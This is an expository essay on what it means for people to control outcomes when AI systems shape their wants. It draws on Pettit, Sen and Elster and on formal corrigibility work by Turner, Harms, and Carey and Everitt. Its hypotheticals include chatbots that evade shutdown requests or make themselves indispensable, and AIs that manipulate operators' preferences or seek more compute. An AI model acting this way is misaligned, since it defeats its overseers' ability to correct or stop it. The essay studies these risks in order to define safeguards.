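# Human control over outcomes when AI systems shape what people want

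## What does it mean for people to control an outcome?

Human control over outcomes is a standard for judging how well a society has come through the transition to advanced AI, the period in which AI systems match and then outdo people at most kinds of work. By this standard, the transition succeeds only if people still decide what happens, whether or not they decide wisely. A common counterfactual definition is that people control an outcome if it would have been different had they wanted something different. AI systems complicate this definition because some of them also affect what people want. A chatbot that argues one side of a local dispute, a news feed, or a companion app that someone talks to every night can change the wants that are supposed to determine the outcome.

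### Control as a minimum

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman say their company's core belief is that AI should maximise human empowerment and keep people in control of the future. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control* that they would rather never build superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly everything, than surrender humanity's control over its future in the process. They added that even a perfectly aligned system, one that pursues the aims people meant it to have, may be beyond control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. So they want AI both to behave well and to remain under human control, and they treat these as separate requirements.

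The same demand also comes from well outside the industry. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), signed by more than 900 people and 313 organisations, includes the sentence "Humanity must remain in control". Its signatories include the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon, and Barack Obama's former national security adviser Susan Rice. Bannon and Rice probably could not agree on a full description of the good society, but both signed the declaration. The campaign also published a poll of 1,004 likely US voters, in which 80% chose humans in charge with strong oversight and limits, and 10% chose fast, lightly regulated AI. Because the first option combined control with oversight and limits, the poll is weak evidence of support for control in particular, but it is consistent with the idea that people with very different politics can accept human control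 as a standard.

Human control is a low bar in one respect, because a society can be fully in control of its future and still choose badly. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) describes one prevailing approach as trying to avoid futures of roughly zero value, those in which humans go extinct or a misaligned AI takes over. He argues that this is too little to aim for, since a future can avoid both disasters and still fall far short of what was possible. Keeping humans in control is a somewhat more demanding goal than survival, but it is similarly modest. In a separate note for Forethought, the research organisation that published the essays, MacAskill writes that working out an ideal end state for society and then aiming at it has a bad track record, which is a reason for modesty.

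*What Success Might Look Like*, an essay that sketches a good future with superintelligent AI, adds that people need control so that they can correct mistakes in an AI's aims. Its central figure, Alice, runs a company whose AI works at a level she cannot follow, and the essay treats her meaningful control over the company and its AI as the fundamental condition of success. It argues that fixing an AI's aims permanently would be a poor bet because human values are vague and keep changing. People therefore need to be able to redirect AI systems even when the systems are strongly convinced that they already know what people want. If somebody later finds a fixed set of aims worth having, people who are still in control can adopt it then. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, a plan for handing AIs virtually all the work of managing AI risk, still reserves for humans the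 long-run decisions that depend on values, such as how to govern the Earth.

Much of this standard's appeal is that nobody has to say in advance what a good outcome would be, because that depends on what people turn out to want. But this means the standard relies heavily on those wants, and it provides no other way to judge an outcome if something has gone wrong with them.

### Controlling an AI and controlling what happens

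In these debates, "control" can mean control over an AI system or control over an outcome, and writers often switch between the two. The first meaning is more common. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, with no clear path to regaining it. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) distinguishes control from oversight, which policy writers tend to conflate, and places control before or during a system's operation, but it still treats the AI system as the thing being controlled.

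The other object of control is the outcome, such as whether the town gets its hospital, whether there is food in the shops, or who wins the election. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) criticizes the literature for mostly discussing loss of control of AI and seldom asking about loss of control of what people ultimately care about. Its example is a farmer who cannot cook. He may have shaped the natural world to his purposes well enough to get a great harvest, but he will still go hungry.

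Either kind of control can fail while the other holds up, at least for a while. People may keep formal command of an AI even when that command is of little use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, an October 2026 analysis of catastrophic risk, describes an organisation that still has the authority to shut a system down but has no acceptable way to keep essential services going afterwards, and a person who approves decisions without being able to evaluate them. The analysis therefore treats control as a property of the whole arrangement of people, machines and procedures, and placing a human somewhere in the chain of decisions is not enough to secure it.

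People can also lose control of an outcome without an AI taking control of it. Chin and colleagues give the example of courts flooded with fake evidence made with AI. Judges may no longer be able to reach reliable verdicts, even though no AI is deciding cases. Chin and colleagues also argue that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI systems. That claim is more contestable, since a sufficiently capable AI that nobody can direct could presumably interfere with most of those things. But even if controlling AI turns out to be necessary for controlling outcomes, it is plainly not enough.

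Some official documents have begun to cover both kinds of loss of control. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the usual definition, in which AI systems escape human control, but adds that control could also be lost gradually, as AI systems acquire more economic, cultural and governmental influence. This could happen without any system disobeying anyone. Cultural influence, in particular, works largely by shaping what people want.

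### Wants, beliefs and values

An *outcome* is what ends up happening, such as one plan going ahead rather than another. A *want*, or preference, is the ranking of outcomes on which a person acts or votes. A *belief* is something a person takes to be true, and a *value* is a lasting principle by which they judge their own wants and actions. For example, a resident may believe that a new road will make the school run safer, value children's safety above drivers' convenience, and so want the road built rather than not.

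What people want depends on both their beliefs and their values, so an adviser can change what someone wants by changing only a belief. If the resident learns that the road will bring lorries past the school gate, she may turn against it without any change in her values. Someone who sees only her changed vote can't tell whether she learned something new or came to care more about children or less about drivers.

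A ranking also records preferences at only one moment. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) describe preferences as layered processes that keep changing as people interact with the world, including AI systems, and they object to treating preferences as a fixed target for an AI to satisfy. A ranking from one moment is still good enough for many purposes. An election, for example, has to count what people want on the day. But a claim about "what people want" is incomplete unless it specifies a time.

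The remaining term is *counterfactual dependence*. One thing depends counterfactually on another when changing the second would have changed the first. A lamp that is on depends in this way on its switch, because it would have been off if the switch had been down. People want the sun to rise tomorrow and it will, but as Chin and colleagues point out, it would be odd to say that humanity controls the sunrise, because the sun would rise whatever anyone wanted or did.

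Under the counterfactual account of control, *people control an outcome when it would have been different had they wanted something different.* Chin and colleagues use another definition, the ability to set goals and reliably achieve them, but the idea of "humans deciding" most readily suggests the counterfactual account, which is also easy to apply to a vote.

The account should apply to groups as well as individuals. Hardly any single voter makes a difference in a large election, so if only individuals could have control, nobody would control the result unless it was decided by one vote. It makes more sense to say that the voters control it together, because the result would have been different if enough of them had wanted something else. Chin and colleagues point out more generally that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so a town may control a decision that no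 resident controls alone.

### How an AI can change wants

*Preference shaping* is any effect of an AI system on what people want, whether or not anyone intended it. It has three main channels.

Persuasion is the most familiar way to shape what people want. Someone or something argues a case to change a person's mind. *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence* (Prunkl, 2022) cites Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that used Facebook users' personal data to try to manipulate voters. A conversational AI can persuade differently, by answering each person's objections as they raise them.

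Curation means that an algorithm selects and orders what a person sees. Prunkl's example is Facebook's "emotional contagion" experiment, in which researchers altered the mix of posts in users' feeds to see whether the users' moods would shift to match. The experiment concerned moods, but a feed can influence wants in the same way. Prunkl also describes adaptive preference formation, in which people come to prefer whatever is available to them. A system could cause this by narrowing people's options, without presenting any argument.

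A companion app can change what someone wants through the person's relationship with it. A retired man might talk to one every evening and complain about his children. The app, built to be agreeable, would take his side, and after a year he might no longer want them to visit, even though the app never argued for that or hid anything from him. *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* lists manipulation, "sycophantic validation" (flattering agreement) and "attachment formation" as means by which AI should not cause compulsive use. The same concern applies to their effect on what people want.

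In practice the channels overlap. A companion can persuade, and an adviser that answers a question also chooses which facts to mention. *What Success Might Look Like* assumes a world in which nearly everything people know about events beyond their own experience comes through AI. It therefore proposes that the core values trained into AI from the start include not controlling people to make their feedback more predictable, which is what a social media recommender does. If Alice's assistant had spent years making her easy to please, her control over her company would be worth much less.

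Prunkl distinguishes agency from authenticity. *Agency* is the ability to act on one's beliefs and values, with meaningful options to choose from. *Authenticity* means that those beliefs and values are one's own, not the product of manipulative or distorting outside influences. The two need different protections. A passenger who cannot override the main functions of a driverless car has a problem of agency, while a voter deceived by a campaign has a problem of authenticity, even though she votes freely. On the counterfactual account as it stands, control depends only on whether outcomes respond to what people want, which is much closer to agency.

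### A town, two plans and an adviser

Suppose a town of 1,000 voters must choose between plan A and plan B for a piece of land. Everyone votes for the plan they want, the count is honest, and the council carries out the majority's choice. Most voters ask the same AI adviser what each plan would cost, how it would affect traffic, and which would suit a family like theirs. The council can switch the adviser off at any time, and the adviser has always followed instructions. This is not a loss of control under the definition in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

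At first 600 voters prefer A and 400 prefer B. After some months of advice, 550 prefer B and 450 prefer A on polling day, so at least 150 people have moved from A to B, and more if anyone moved the other way. B wins, and the council builds it.

We assume for now that the advice changed their minds. On polling day, the result depended on what the voters wanted. If 51 of the 550 had wanted A instead, A would have won by 501 votes to 499, and the council would have built it. But without the advice in the preceding months, the original 600 would have stayed with A, and A would have won the same honest count.

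The story leaves open whether the adviser's arguments were good, whether anyone at the company that made the adviser cared which plan won, and how the people who changed their minds feel about it. Someone could plausibly argue from the facts given that the voters controlled the result, or that the adviser did, or the company, or nobody.

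## Why is getting what you want not enough for control?

People can get everything they want without having any control over it. Suppose a governor ruled the town from the earlier example and chose between plans A and B without consulting anyone. The residents want A, and the governor builds it because he prefers it for his own reasons. The residents are pleased, but they got what they wanted by luck, since he would have built A even if they had wanted B.

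In *Capability and Freedom* (2001), a defense of the economist and philosopher Amartya Sen, the political philosopher Philip Pettit argues that getting what you want by luck does not make you free, however reliable the luck is. On his view, I am free in a choice between A and B only if I get what I prefer "because it is my preference, and not for any other reason". If a town's governor had the same tastes as its residents, the residents might get their way for forty years without having decided anything.

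The same thought underlies the republican tradition in politics, which runs from Cicero and other defenders of the Roman Republic to the American revolutionaries. Drawing on that tradition, Pettit argues in *The Control Theory of Legitimacy* (2019) that a state's monopoly of power over its citizens is morally justified only if they share equally in controlling what it does in their name. Large benefits and expert, virtuous officials are not enough, because a state may offer both and still have its citizens in its power.

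None of this will persuade someone who cares only about how well people's lives go, since the governor's town gets the same plan a democratic town would have chosen. The case shows that control is different from satisfaction, but showing that control is worth having for its own sake takes a further argument.

### Ceasing to want what is out of reach

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the historian of ideas Isaiah Berlin described liberty as the absence of obstacles to a person's desires. By 1969, when he republished the lecture with a new introduction, he had recognized that this definition was a mistake, because it implies that people can become free by getting rid of any desire they can't satisfy.

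Pettit illustrates the point with a prisoner who wants to leave prison. Suppose the prisoner trains himself to prefer staying. He now gets what he prefers, so he counts as free under the definition, although he is still locked in. Berlin accepted that learning to want only what is available might make a person happier or safer, but he denied that it would make them freer.

Freedom therefore also depends on what would happen if the person wanted something else. The prisoner who likes his cell is unfree because he would have to stay there even if he came to hate it. Pettit calls the missing feature *content-independence*, meaning that a person must get A if they prefer A and B if they prefer B. Sen had criticized standard consumer theory on similar grounds, because it values a set of options by the best one in it. By that measure, a diner loses nothing if the restaurant removes every dish except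 the one they were about to order. The argument rests on an intuition about the prisoner. A Stoic might reply that he has become free in the way that matters most, though few people would accept that reply from the prison governor.

Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) used the same phenomenon against utilitarianism, or at least the version that judges a society by how far it satisfies people's wants. In the fable, a fox who cannot reach some grapes decides that they are sour. A utilitarian would see no loss in keeping the grapes from him, because he does not want them. Yet he stopped wanting them only because he was convinced that he could not have them. Elster asks why want satisfaction should be the test of justice when "individual wants themselves may be shaped by a process that preempts the choice". The fox in the fable changes his belief about the grapes. The case is harder if he is right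 about how they taste but no longer wants them. Elster calls a want of this sort an *adaptive preference*.

Adaptive preferences, which shift to fit people's circumstances, cause two problems for utilitarians. If people's wants adapted without limit, telling a government to satisfy them would give it no guidance, because people would come to want whatever it did. Even when this does give guidance, the guidance can be wrong. Few would say that a country should deny some of its people an education because they have learned not to hope for one.

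Elster objected to only some cases of fitting one's desires to the world. A Buddhist who sets out to want less is acting deliberately and possibly wisely, which Elster calls *character planning*, whereas the fox's desire changes through a process he is unaware of. Luc Bovens, in *Sour grapes and character planning* (1992), argues instead that the two differ because character planning leaves a person with a coherent set of preferences and sour grapes does not. Elster's distinction depends on how a want arose, a question that became central to some later theories of personal autonomy.

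Elster also suggested a practical check. If someone wants to do something and knows they are free to do it or not, the lack of an alternative cannot explain why they want it.

### Letting others pull the levers

Satisfaction may not be enough for control, but Sen thought it was too much to require people to make every choice themselves. His *Liberty as Control* (1982) examined the idea that liberty consists in exercising control, where "control" means making the choice yourself. The following year he wrote, "To see liberty exclusively in terms of who is exercising control is inadequate".

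Sen's example, as Pettit reports it, is a patient who does not want a certain treatment and is now unconscious. The doctors think the patient is less likely to recover without it, but they withhold it out of respect for the patient's wishes. Although the patient chooses nothing at the time, what the patient would have chosen determines what happens. Sen counts this as *indirect liberty*, in which other people may act for a person provided that they do what the person would choose.

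Pettit assumes that what a person "would choose" must express a disposition the person actually has now. The doctors therefore have to consult their actual patient, as that patient currently is. They can't give the treatment and justify it by pointing out that a more cautious patient would have agreed to it.

Pettit describes several arrangements that could meet the condition. The people acting for someone might follow that person's current requests or past instructions. They might guess what the person wants, knowing that they will lose their jobs if they guess badly. They might also be unaware of the person's wishes, so long as the person accepts the arrangement only because it delivers the right results and would step in if it stopped delivering them. In that last case the person has what Pettit calls *virtual* control, which he discusses alongside active control in *Freedom in the Spirit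 of Sen*. Someone who leaves the garden to a gardener for years, but would speak up at once if the roses disappeared, has virtual control of the garden.

So people can delegate a great deal and still have control. The philosopher G. A. Cohen had accused Sen of an "athletic" picture of the good life, in which people flourish only by actively choosing most of what happens to them. Pettit replies that a person's preference can be decisive even while they are resting or unconscious. By the same reasoning, Alice, the company owner who cannot follow her AI's work, doesn't need to make its decisions herself to control her company, but the results do need to change if her wishes change.

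Cohen's second complaint was that some of Sen's cases of indirect liberty are really cases where a person's preference just happens to be satisfied. If he is right, they are like the case of the governor who happened to like plan A. Pettit does not try to answer this complaint on Sen's behalf.

### When the kindness runs out

Sen's condition also leaves people dependent on the goodwill of whoever makes the decisions. A kinder governor might read every letter from the residents and build whatever they ask for. They would get A if they wanted A and B if they wanted B, so the arrangement is content-independent. But nothing obliges him to continue, and he could decide at any time to build something they don't want.

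Pettit says that preferences in such a town are only *favour-dependently* decisive, and he reuses Berlin's reasoning to argue that this isn't freedom. If the masters' goodwill were enough, someone they disliked and constantly obstructed could become free by learning to like them, flatter them or keep out of their sight. Pettit finds this as absurd as the prisoner's conversion. In both cases, people would become free by adjusting themselves to a power that remains unchanged.

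The table sets the two governors beside the council from the earlier example, which has to carry out the majority's choice.

| Who decides | Town wants A | Town wants B | Town wants B, but the decider has turned against the town |
|---|---|---|---|
| A governor who happens to like A | A | A | A |
| A governor who enjoys pleasing the town | A | B | Whatever he likes |
| A council that has to carry out the vote | A | B | B |

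When the town wants A, all three arrangements produce A. If the town never changed its mind, an observer who recorded only what it wanted and what it got could not tell the arrangements apart, even after years.

The demand for security against other people's ill will is more controversial than the demand for content-independence. Jonah Goldwater defends the rival liberal view that people are free as long as nobody interferes with them. He argues that in the supposed cases of unfreedom without interference, somebody is in fact interfering. Another difficulty is that every arrangement depends on someone's cooperation. The council carries out the vote because clerks and judges do their jobs, and they could all refuse. Pettit can answer that independence from favour comes in degrees, according to how hard it is for others to impose their will. A council that would face the courts and then an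 election if it ignored the vote is much more constrained than a governor who would face nobody. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) compares his ideal of non-domination, which means not living under another's power in this way, with a competing ideal of non-subordination.

### Influence with a direction

A town could have secure influence over its governor and still not control him, because control, for Pettit, is influence that gives a process a direction. In his example, a man who stands in the middle of a crossroads waving his arms affects the traffic but causes chaos, while a police officer in the same spot gets the cars to move in a pattern.

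Pettit (2013) applies this to government in *Democratic control*, a chapter of his book *On the People's Terms*. Pettit argues that popular control requires citizens to have an "individualized, unconditioned and efficacious influence" over government and to use it to steer the state in "a direction that they find acceptable". Influence is individualized when every citizen has an equal share in it, and unconditioned when it does not depend on anyone's goodwill. It is efficacious when it is strong enough that citizens who lose out on a decision can put this down to bad luck, without suspecting that somebody else's will is ruling them. Pettit counts a direction as acceptable if people are in fact disposed to accept it, whether or not they ought to.

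It is difficult to ensure that policy moves in a direction citizens accept. In Pettit's model of democracy, citizens argue for policies by appealing to considerations that everyone regards as relevant. Over time, this produces norms that everyone accepts and that rule out some policies. Ingham (2015), in *Theorems and Models in Political Theory*, objects that a policy can comply with all the shared norms and still be unacceptable to every citizen, because each may hold some further principle, not shared by all, that the policy violates.

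Ingham then shows that, in this model, a government can drop a policy because a citizen has come to favor it. Suppose there are two citizens, and a government that likes policy z best, then x, then y. Both citizens accept a principle of equal opportunity that rules out z. The second also believes in rewarding merit, which for her rules out x as well. Only shared principles constrain the government, so it may choose x or y, and it chooses x. Later the second citizen replaces both her principles with one that permits only x. But equal opportunity was the only shared principle ruling out z, and she no longer accepts it, so the government switches to z. Ingham also proves that popular control, as Pettit models it, either allows perverse responses of this kind or lets one citizen's attitudes alone determine policy, as a dictator's would.

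The example also shows a weakness in the simple counterfactual account, which requires only that the outcome would have been different if people had wanted something else. The government's choice changed with the second citizen's attitudes, yet she hardly controlled it. Control requires that the outcome would have changed *to what people would then have wanted*. The two requirements are equivalent when there are only two plans and the town already has the one it wants, because the only different outcome is the other plan. With three or more options, the outcome could change to one that people wouldn't have wanted.

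### The wants themselves

These arguments establish that people can get what they want without controlling the outcome. They have control only if the outcome would have changed to match had they wanted something different, and on Pettit's view, only if this holds even when those in power would prefer otherwise. The town's vote meets both conditions, since plan A would have won if enough people had changed their votes, and the council had to build the winner whether it liked it or not.

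To test whether the residents depend on someone's favour, Pettit holds their preferences fixed and asks what would happen if the powerful became less kind. This works well for finding a governor who might overrule the town, but poorly for finding an AI adviser who influences the residents' preferences, because the test holds fixed what the adviser changes. Pettit's requirement that an imagined choice express the person's present dispositions has a similar limitation. It protects the unconscious patient from doctors who might invent a choice for them, but the voters' dispositions on polling day already reflect months of advice.

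Elster comes closest to the problem, since he asks where wants come from. But he is mainly concerned with people adapting their wants to what is possible. The town passes his test because both plans were available and every voter knew it, so nobody came to want B for lack of an alternative. Pettit's model of democracy does allow for views that change. It requires that the considerations citizens offer carry weight given everyone's views "as they actually are or can be brought to be", a phrase Ingham quotes. The phrase does not specify who may change those views, a question that has long worried democratic theorists who write about manufactured opinion.

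In his 1997 book *Republicanism*, Pettit counts the deceptive or non-rational shaping of people's beliefs and desires as a form of interference. That would cover an adviser that lied to the town about traffic, but it is much less clear that it would cover one that told the truth and chose which truths to mention first.

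## How has control been defined mathematically?

Pettit's requirement that people get A if they prefer A and B if they prefer B is already close to a formula. AI safety researchers have formalized the idea in several ways, starting from the more practical worry of whether people could still correct a capable AI that turned out to have the wrong aims. They call an AI *corrigible* if it allows such correction. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, quote an influential 2015 definition by Nate Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible AI tolerates or helps with attempts to alter it or turn it off, and does not try to manipulate or deceive its programmers. It is fairly easy to represent an off switch mathematically, but it has proved much harder to represent manipulation.

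### Pancakes, donuts and dogs

In 2020 the AI researcher Alex Turner suggested that people want corrigible AI mainly because they don't want AI to get in their way. He called this property *non-obstruction*. In his set-up, a goal is a function $P$ that gives a score to every way things could end up. A person with goal $P$ follows $\text{pol}(P)$, the best plan for $P$ that they can come up with. Write $V_P(\text{on})$ for the score, as measured by $P$, that this person can expect with the AI switched on, and $V_P(\text{off})$ for the score they can expect without it. The AI is non-obstructive for a set $S$ of goals if

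$$V_P(\text{on}) \ge V_P(\text{off}) \quad \text{for every goal } P \text{ in } S.$$

In other words, whichever of these goals you happened to have, switching the AI on would not make you worse at achieving it.

Turner illustrates this with a small game. A person decides whether to switch on an AI. If they leave it off, they choose between donuts and dogs. If they switch it on, the AI chooses between pancakes, donuts and dogs, and the game ends. Suppose the AI will choose pancakes. It does not obstruct someone who scores pancakes 10, donuts 5 and dogs 0, because they get 10 with the AI on and 5 with it off. It does obstruct someone who scores dogs 10, donuts 5 and pancakes 0, because they get 0 with the AI on and 10 with it off.

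No other fixed choice would help. An AI that always picks donuts obstructs everyone who prefers dogs to donuts, and one that always picks dogs obstructs everyone with the opposite preference. Once the AI is on, the outcome no longer depends on what the person wants. They can only hope that the AI's choice suits them, as in the town whose governor happened to like plan A.

An AI can avoid obstructing people by leaving them a choice. If the game had one more move, in which the person named one of the three options and the AI provided it, everyone would get the best of three options instead of the best of two. An AI could also avoid obstructing people, even two with opposite goals, by giving them a lot of money and then shutting down. The definition concerns what actually happens, so the AI's intentions don't matter.

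Turner also offers a rough test of manipulation. Suppose you ask an AI to help you choose shoes, and you end up buying blue ones. If you would have bought blue shoes whatever your initial preferences were, the AI has probably manipulated you.

Turner's test uses the preferences people had before the conversation. In the town, the result on polling day depended on what the voters wanted. But to apply the test, we have to go back several months and work out how the town would have voted if it had started with 600 voters for B, or with an even split. If it would have chosen B every time, the adviser was probably steering it.

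The test can also give false alarms. If the adviser pointed out that the site floods under plan A, any town might switch to plan B, and few people would call that manipulation. Turner suspects that "manipulation" may be the wrong thing to define directly. Non-obstruction deals with it indirectly, because outcomes are always scored by the person's goal $P$. If an AI tricks someone who wants dogs into choosing pancakes, it has obstructed them, even if they are pleased at the time. This assumes the person has an underlying goal that doesn't change, which Turner admits is unrealistic.

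Under the comparison with "off", an AI that destroyed the world would count as obstructing nobody if some other AI were about to destroy it anyway. Turner addresses this by limiting the comparison to a period such as a month and considering what people could achieve in that time by their own efforts.

One critic objected to requiring that the inequality hold for every goal separately. Suppose people don't yet know whether they want P or Q, and their current plan is ideal for Q but achieves only 40% of what they could get for P. An AI knows of a plan that is 99% as good for Q and far better for P. They would surely want to hear about it, but the inequality would forbid the AI from telling them, because anyone who turned out to want Q would lose 1%. Turner and the critic agreed that a small margin would fix the likely cases, such as requiring that people keep at least 98% of what they could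 have achieved.

Turner has also proposed a measure of corrigibility that does not refer to goals. It is the greatest possible *mutual information* between the person's way of behaving now and the AI's way of behaving at some later time, which means the most you could learn about the second from the first. The measure is zero if the AI will behave the same way whatever the person does, and one bit if the person has two ways of behaving and each reliably leads the AI to behave differently.

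### The queen's dinner

Non-obstruction separates AIs that get in people's way from AIs that don't, but it does not measure how much control anyone has. In 2024 Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to measure this under the name of *power*. For Harms, a person has power over something when their values shape it by way of their actions. The formula is

$$\text{power}(x) = \mathbb{E}[v(d)] - \mathbb{E}[v(d')].$$

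- $x$ is the environment, which includes whatever the AI is doing.
- $v$ is a set of values, represented as a function that scores outcomes, and $v'$ is another set of values.
- $Q$ is a fixed probability distribution over possible values. Both $v$ and $v'$ come from it at random.
- $d$ is the outcome if the person's action comes from $v$, and $d'$ is the outcome if it comes from $v'$.
- $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over all the random draws.

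Power is therefore how much better things turn out, as scored by $v$, when the person acts on $v$ than when they act on some unrelated values. In both cases, everything about the person other than their deliberate action, including their body language, reflects $v'$, so an AI can learn about $v$ only from what the person chooses to do.

Harms's example is a queen ordering dinner. On a scale from −100 to 100, she scores pizza 80, cake 10 and broccoli −50. She orders her favourite 90% of the time and each of the other dishes 5% of the time by mistake. Her servants bring what she ordered 70% of the time and each of the other two dishes 15% of the time. She therefore gets pizza with probability 0.645 and each of the others with probability 0.1775, for an average score of 44.5. If she had ordered according to randomly drawn values instead of her own, each dish would have been equally likely and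 her average score would have been about 13.3. Her power is the difference, about 31, which rises to about 57 with perfect servants.

Now suppose the servants ignore her orders and read her body language, and always bring the dish she really wants. She eats better than before, but her power falls to zero because her actions make no difference. Harms thinks this is the right result. Harms's measure is stricter than Sen's view, in which the unconscious patient's wishes count even though the patient does nothing. On Harms's measure, that patient has no power over the treatment unless we count earlier instructions as actions.

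Power also falls to zero if an AI makes everyone order pizza whatever their values are, perhaps because pizza is the easiest dish to provide. $v$ and $v'$ then lead to the same action, so $d$ and $d'$ have the same probability of being any given dish. If pizza always arrives, the queen scores 80 in both cases, and the difference is zero. The difference is also zero for someone who scores pizza at −50. Like the test with the blue shoes, the formula detects when an AI has stopped people's actions from depending on what they want.

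Harms fixes $Q$ in advance, giving more weight to simpler sets of values. Harms found that if $Q$ instead reflected the values people are actually likely to have, an AI could often raise people's measured power just by making their values more random. Fixing $Q$ removes that incentive but doesn't discourage the AI from altering people's values, so Harms adds a separate penalty for doing so.

### A misplaced minus sign

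In 2025 Harms withdrew the formula because of a flaw in the term after the minus sign. An AI that maximises power can increase it by raising $v(d)$, as Harms intended, but also by lowering $v(d')$.

A simplified case shows how bad this could get. Suppose half of all people want plan A and half want plan B. Everyone scores the plan they want at 100, the other plan at 0 and a ruined town at −100. Two AIs can each see what a person asks for and what they really value, and can bring about any outcome. The obedient AI builds whatever the person asks for. The perverse AI does the same when the request conflicts with the person's real values, but ruins the town when the request matches them.

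| | Average $v(d)$ | Average $v(d')$ | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obedient AI | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Perverse AI | 0 | −100 | 100 |

In the formula, the person's real values are always $v'$. In the $v(d)$ column, the request comes from $v$, so it matches $v'$ half the time, and the perverse AI ruins the town in those cases. In the $v(d')$ column, the request comes from $v'$ and always matches, so the perverse AI ruins the town every time. Because the formula subtracts the $v(d')$ column, ruining the town every time doubles the measured power.

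People's requests usually match their values, so the perverse AI would behave disastrously in nearly all real cases, even though it would behave well in the imagined cases where people ask for things they don't want.

None of the researchers who had read the proposal had noticed this flaw. The obvious fix is to drop the subtracted term and maximise $\mathbb{E}[v(d)]$, but Harms worries that when someone's instructions are ambiguous, an AI with this objective would serve whatever most simple sets of values have in common, which might include gathering power for itself. He now recommends keeping the formula only as a cautionary tale. The formula failed to express the idea behind it, but that idea still holds, since people who get ruin whenever they ask for what they want plainly have no power.

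### Stopping a chatbot

Carey and Everitt studied a narrower problem, in which a person can give only one instruction. Their example is a highly capable chatbot trained to maximise the time someone spends talking to it. It could keep the person talking by influencing whether they ask it to stop, or it could ignore the request and open a new chat window.

The model has three main variables. $H$ is the person's request, with $H=0$ meaning "shut down". $S$ is whether the AI actually shuts down, with $S=0$ meaning that it does. $U$ is how well things go for the person, with 0 as the neutral level. An AI has *shutdown instructability* if it meets three conditions:

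- **Obedience:** $P(S=0 \mid \text{do}(H=0)) = 1$. Here $\text{do}(H=0)$ means that we set the request to "shut down" regardless of what the person would otherwise have said. The AI must be certain to shut down in that case.
- **Vigilance:** the person asks for shutdown whenever, given what they can observe, they should expect a lower $U$ from letting the AI continue than from stopping it. The AI has to behave in a way that ensures this.
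- **Caution:** $\mathbb{E}[U_{S=0}] \ge 0$, where $U_{S=0}$ is how things would go if the AI shut down. Without this condition, an AI could avoid shutdown by making itself indispensable.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the AI does not leave the person worse off than neutral on average. If continuing would be worse than stopping, a vigilant person asks the AI to stop, and an obedient AI stops. The person therefore does at least as well as if the AI always shut down, and caution ensures that always shutting down is not harmful.

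Obedience applies the counterfactual account of control to a single off switch. An obedient chatbot would stop if asked, even if nobody ever asks. To connect this to Turner's idea, Carey and Everitt restate non-obstruction to allow for people changing their minds. A person's utility function and behaviour can both change, and the AI must still do at least as well for them as shutting down would. Carey and Everitt prove that an AI is non-obstructive in this sense exactly when it is obedient and ensures vigilance. The proof considers only changes of mind that leave a vigilant person vigilant.

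An AI can give people what they want without meeting these conditions. It could manipulate someone into requesting the opposite of what they want, then do the opposite of what they request. The two distortions cancel out, so the AI shuts down when it should. But if the person came to care about simply being obeyed, their expected utility would be −1, compared with 0 if the AI had shut down.

Carey and Everitt develop the same point with an operator who prefers option 0, 1 or 2, each equally likely. An AI decides whether to manipulate the operator, receives a report of their preference, and then picks an option. Manipulation raises the reported number by one, with 2 wrapping round to 0. An AI that knows this can undo the shift by adding two and wrapping round again. For example, if the operator prefers 1, they report 2, and the AI adds two to get 4, which wraps round to 1.

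But suppose this operator resists manipulation and accurately reports 1. The AI still adds two and picks 0, and it makes the same error for every preference, so the operator's expected utility is −2/3. An AI that doesn't manipulate the operator and simply follows the report achieves 2/3 with either kind of operator. A manipulative AI can do slightly better, but only if it correctly guesses how the operator responds.

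This is a good argument against manipulating people and then correcting for it, but in the example manipulation changes only what the operator reports. The operator still prefers option 1 while reporting option 2, so the AI has a true preference to recover. By contrast, the town's voters who switched to plan B wanted it by polling day, so their votes were accurate reports.

Carey and Everitt acknowledge that their definition allows this kind of influence. A shutdown-instructable AI might still affect a person's mood, preferences, or instructions about anything other than shutdown, as long as it does enough good to be worth keeping on. For example, it might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. The definition also depends on the person's true utility function, which nobody can look up. Someone who already had it could build an AI to maximise it directly,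 and would have much less need to give instructions.

Later work has made more progress on correcting AI systems than on defining manipulation. Nayebi's *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* gives an AI five separate objectives, weighted so that a lower-ranked one can never outweigh a higher one: deferring to people, preserving their access to the off switch, telling the truth, having little impact and doing its task. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2026) replaces the usual training signals with a score for how well each action would have served the AI's original goal if it had rejected any updates. An AI scored this way has no reason to resist being updated. In tests on navigation puzzles and code-writing language models, the systems accepted shutdown and changes of goal, and still performed well when nobody changed anything.

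### Counting the goals within reach

Another approach is to measure how many different things people could achieve if they wanted to. An early version is *empowerment*, introduced by Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv in 2005. It measures the most information that someone's actions could carry into the future state of the world. If each of eight buttons reliably produces a different result, the person pressing them has three bits of empowerment, because it takes three yes-or-no questions to pick out one result from eight.

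Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that this older measure has no clear interpretation in terms of achieving goals. It also ignores that people make mistakes. They propose an AI objective that builds up from a single goal to the long-term power of a whole population.

They begin with $C_h^g(s)$, the ability of person $h$ to attain goal $g$ when the world is in state $s$. It is 1 if the goal already holds. Otherwise it is the probability that the person will attain it, reduced by a discount factor $\gamma_h$ for each step they have to wait. The power of person $h$ then combines all their possible goals:

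$$I_h(s) = \log_2 \sum_{g} C_h^g(s)^{\zeta}.$$

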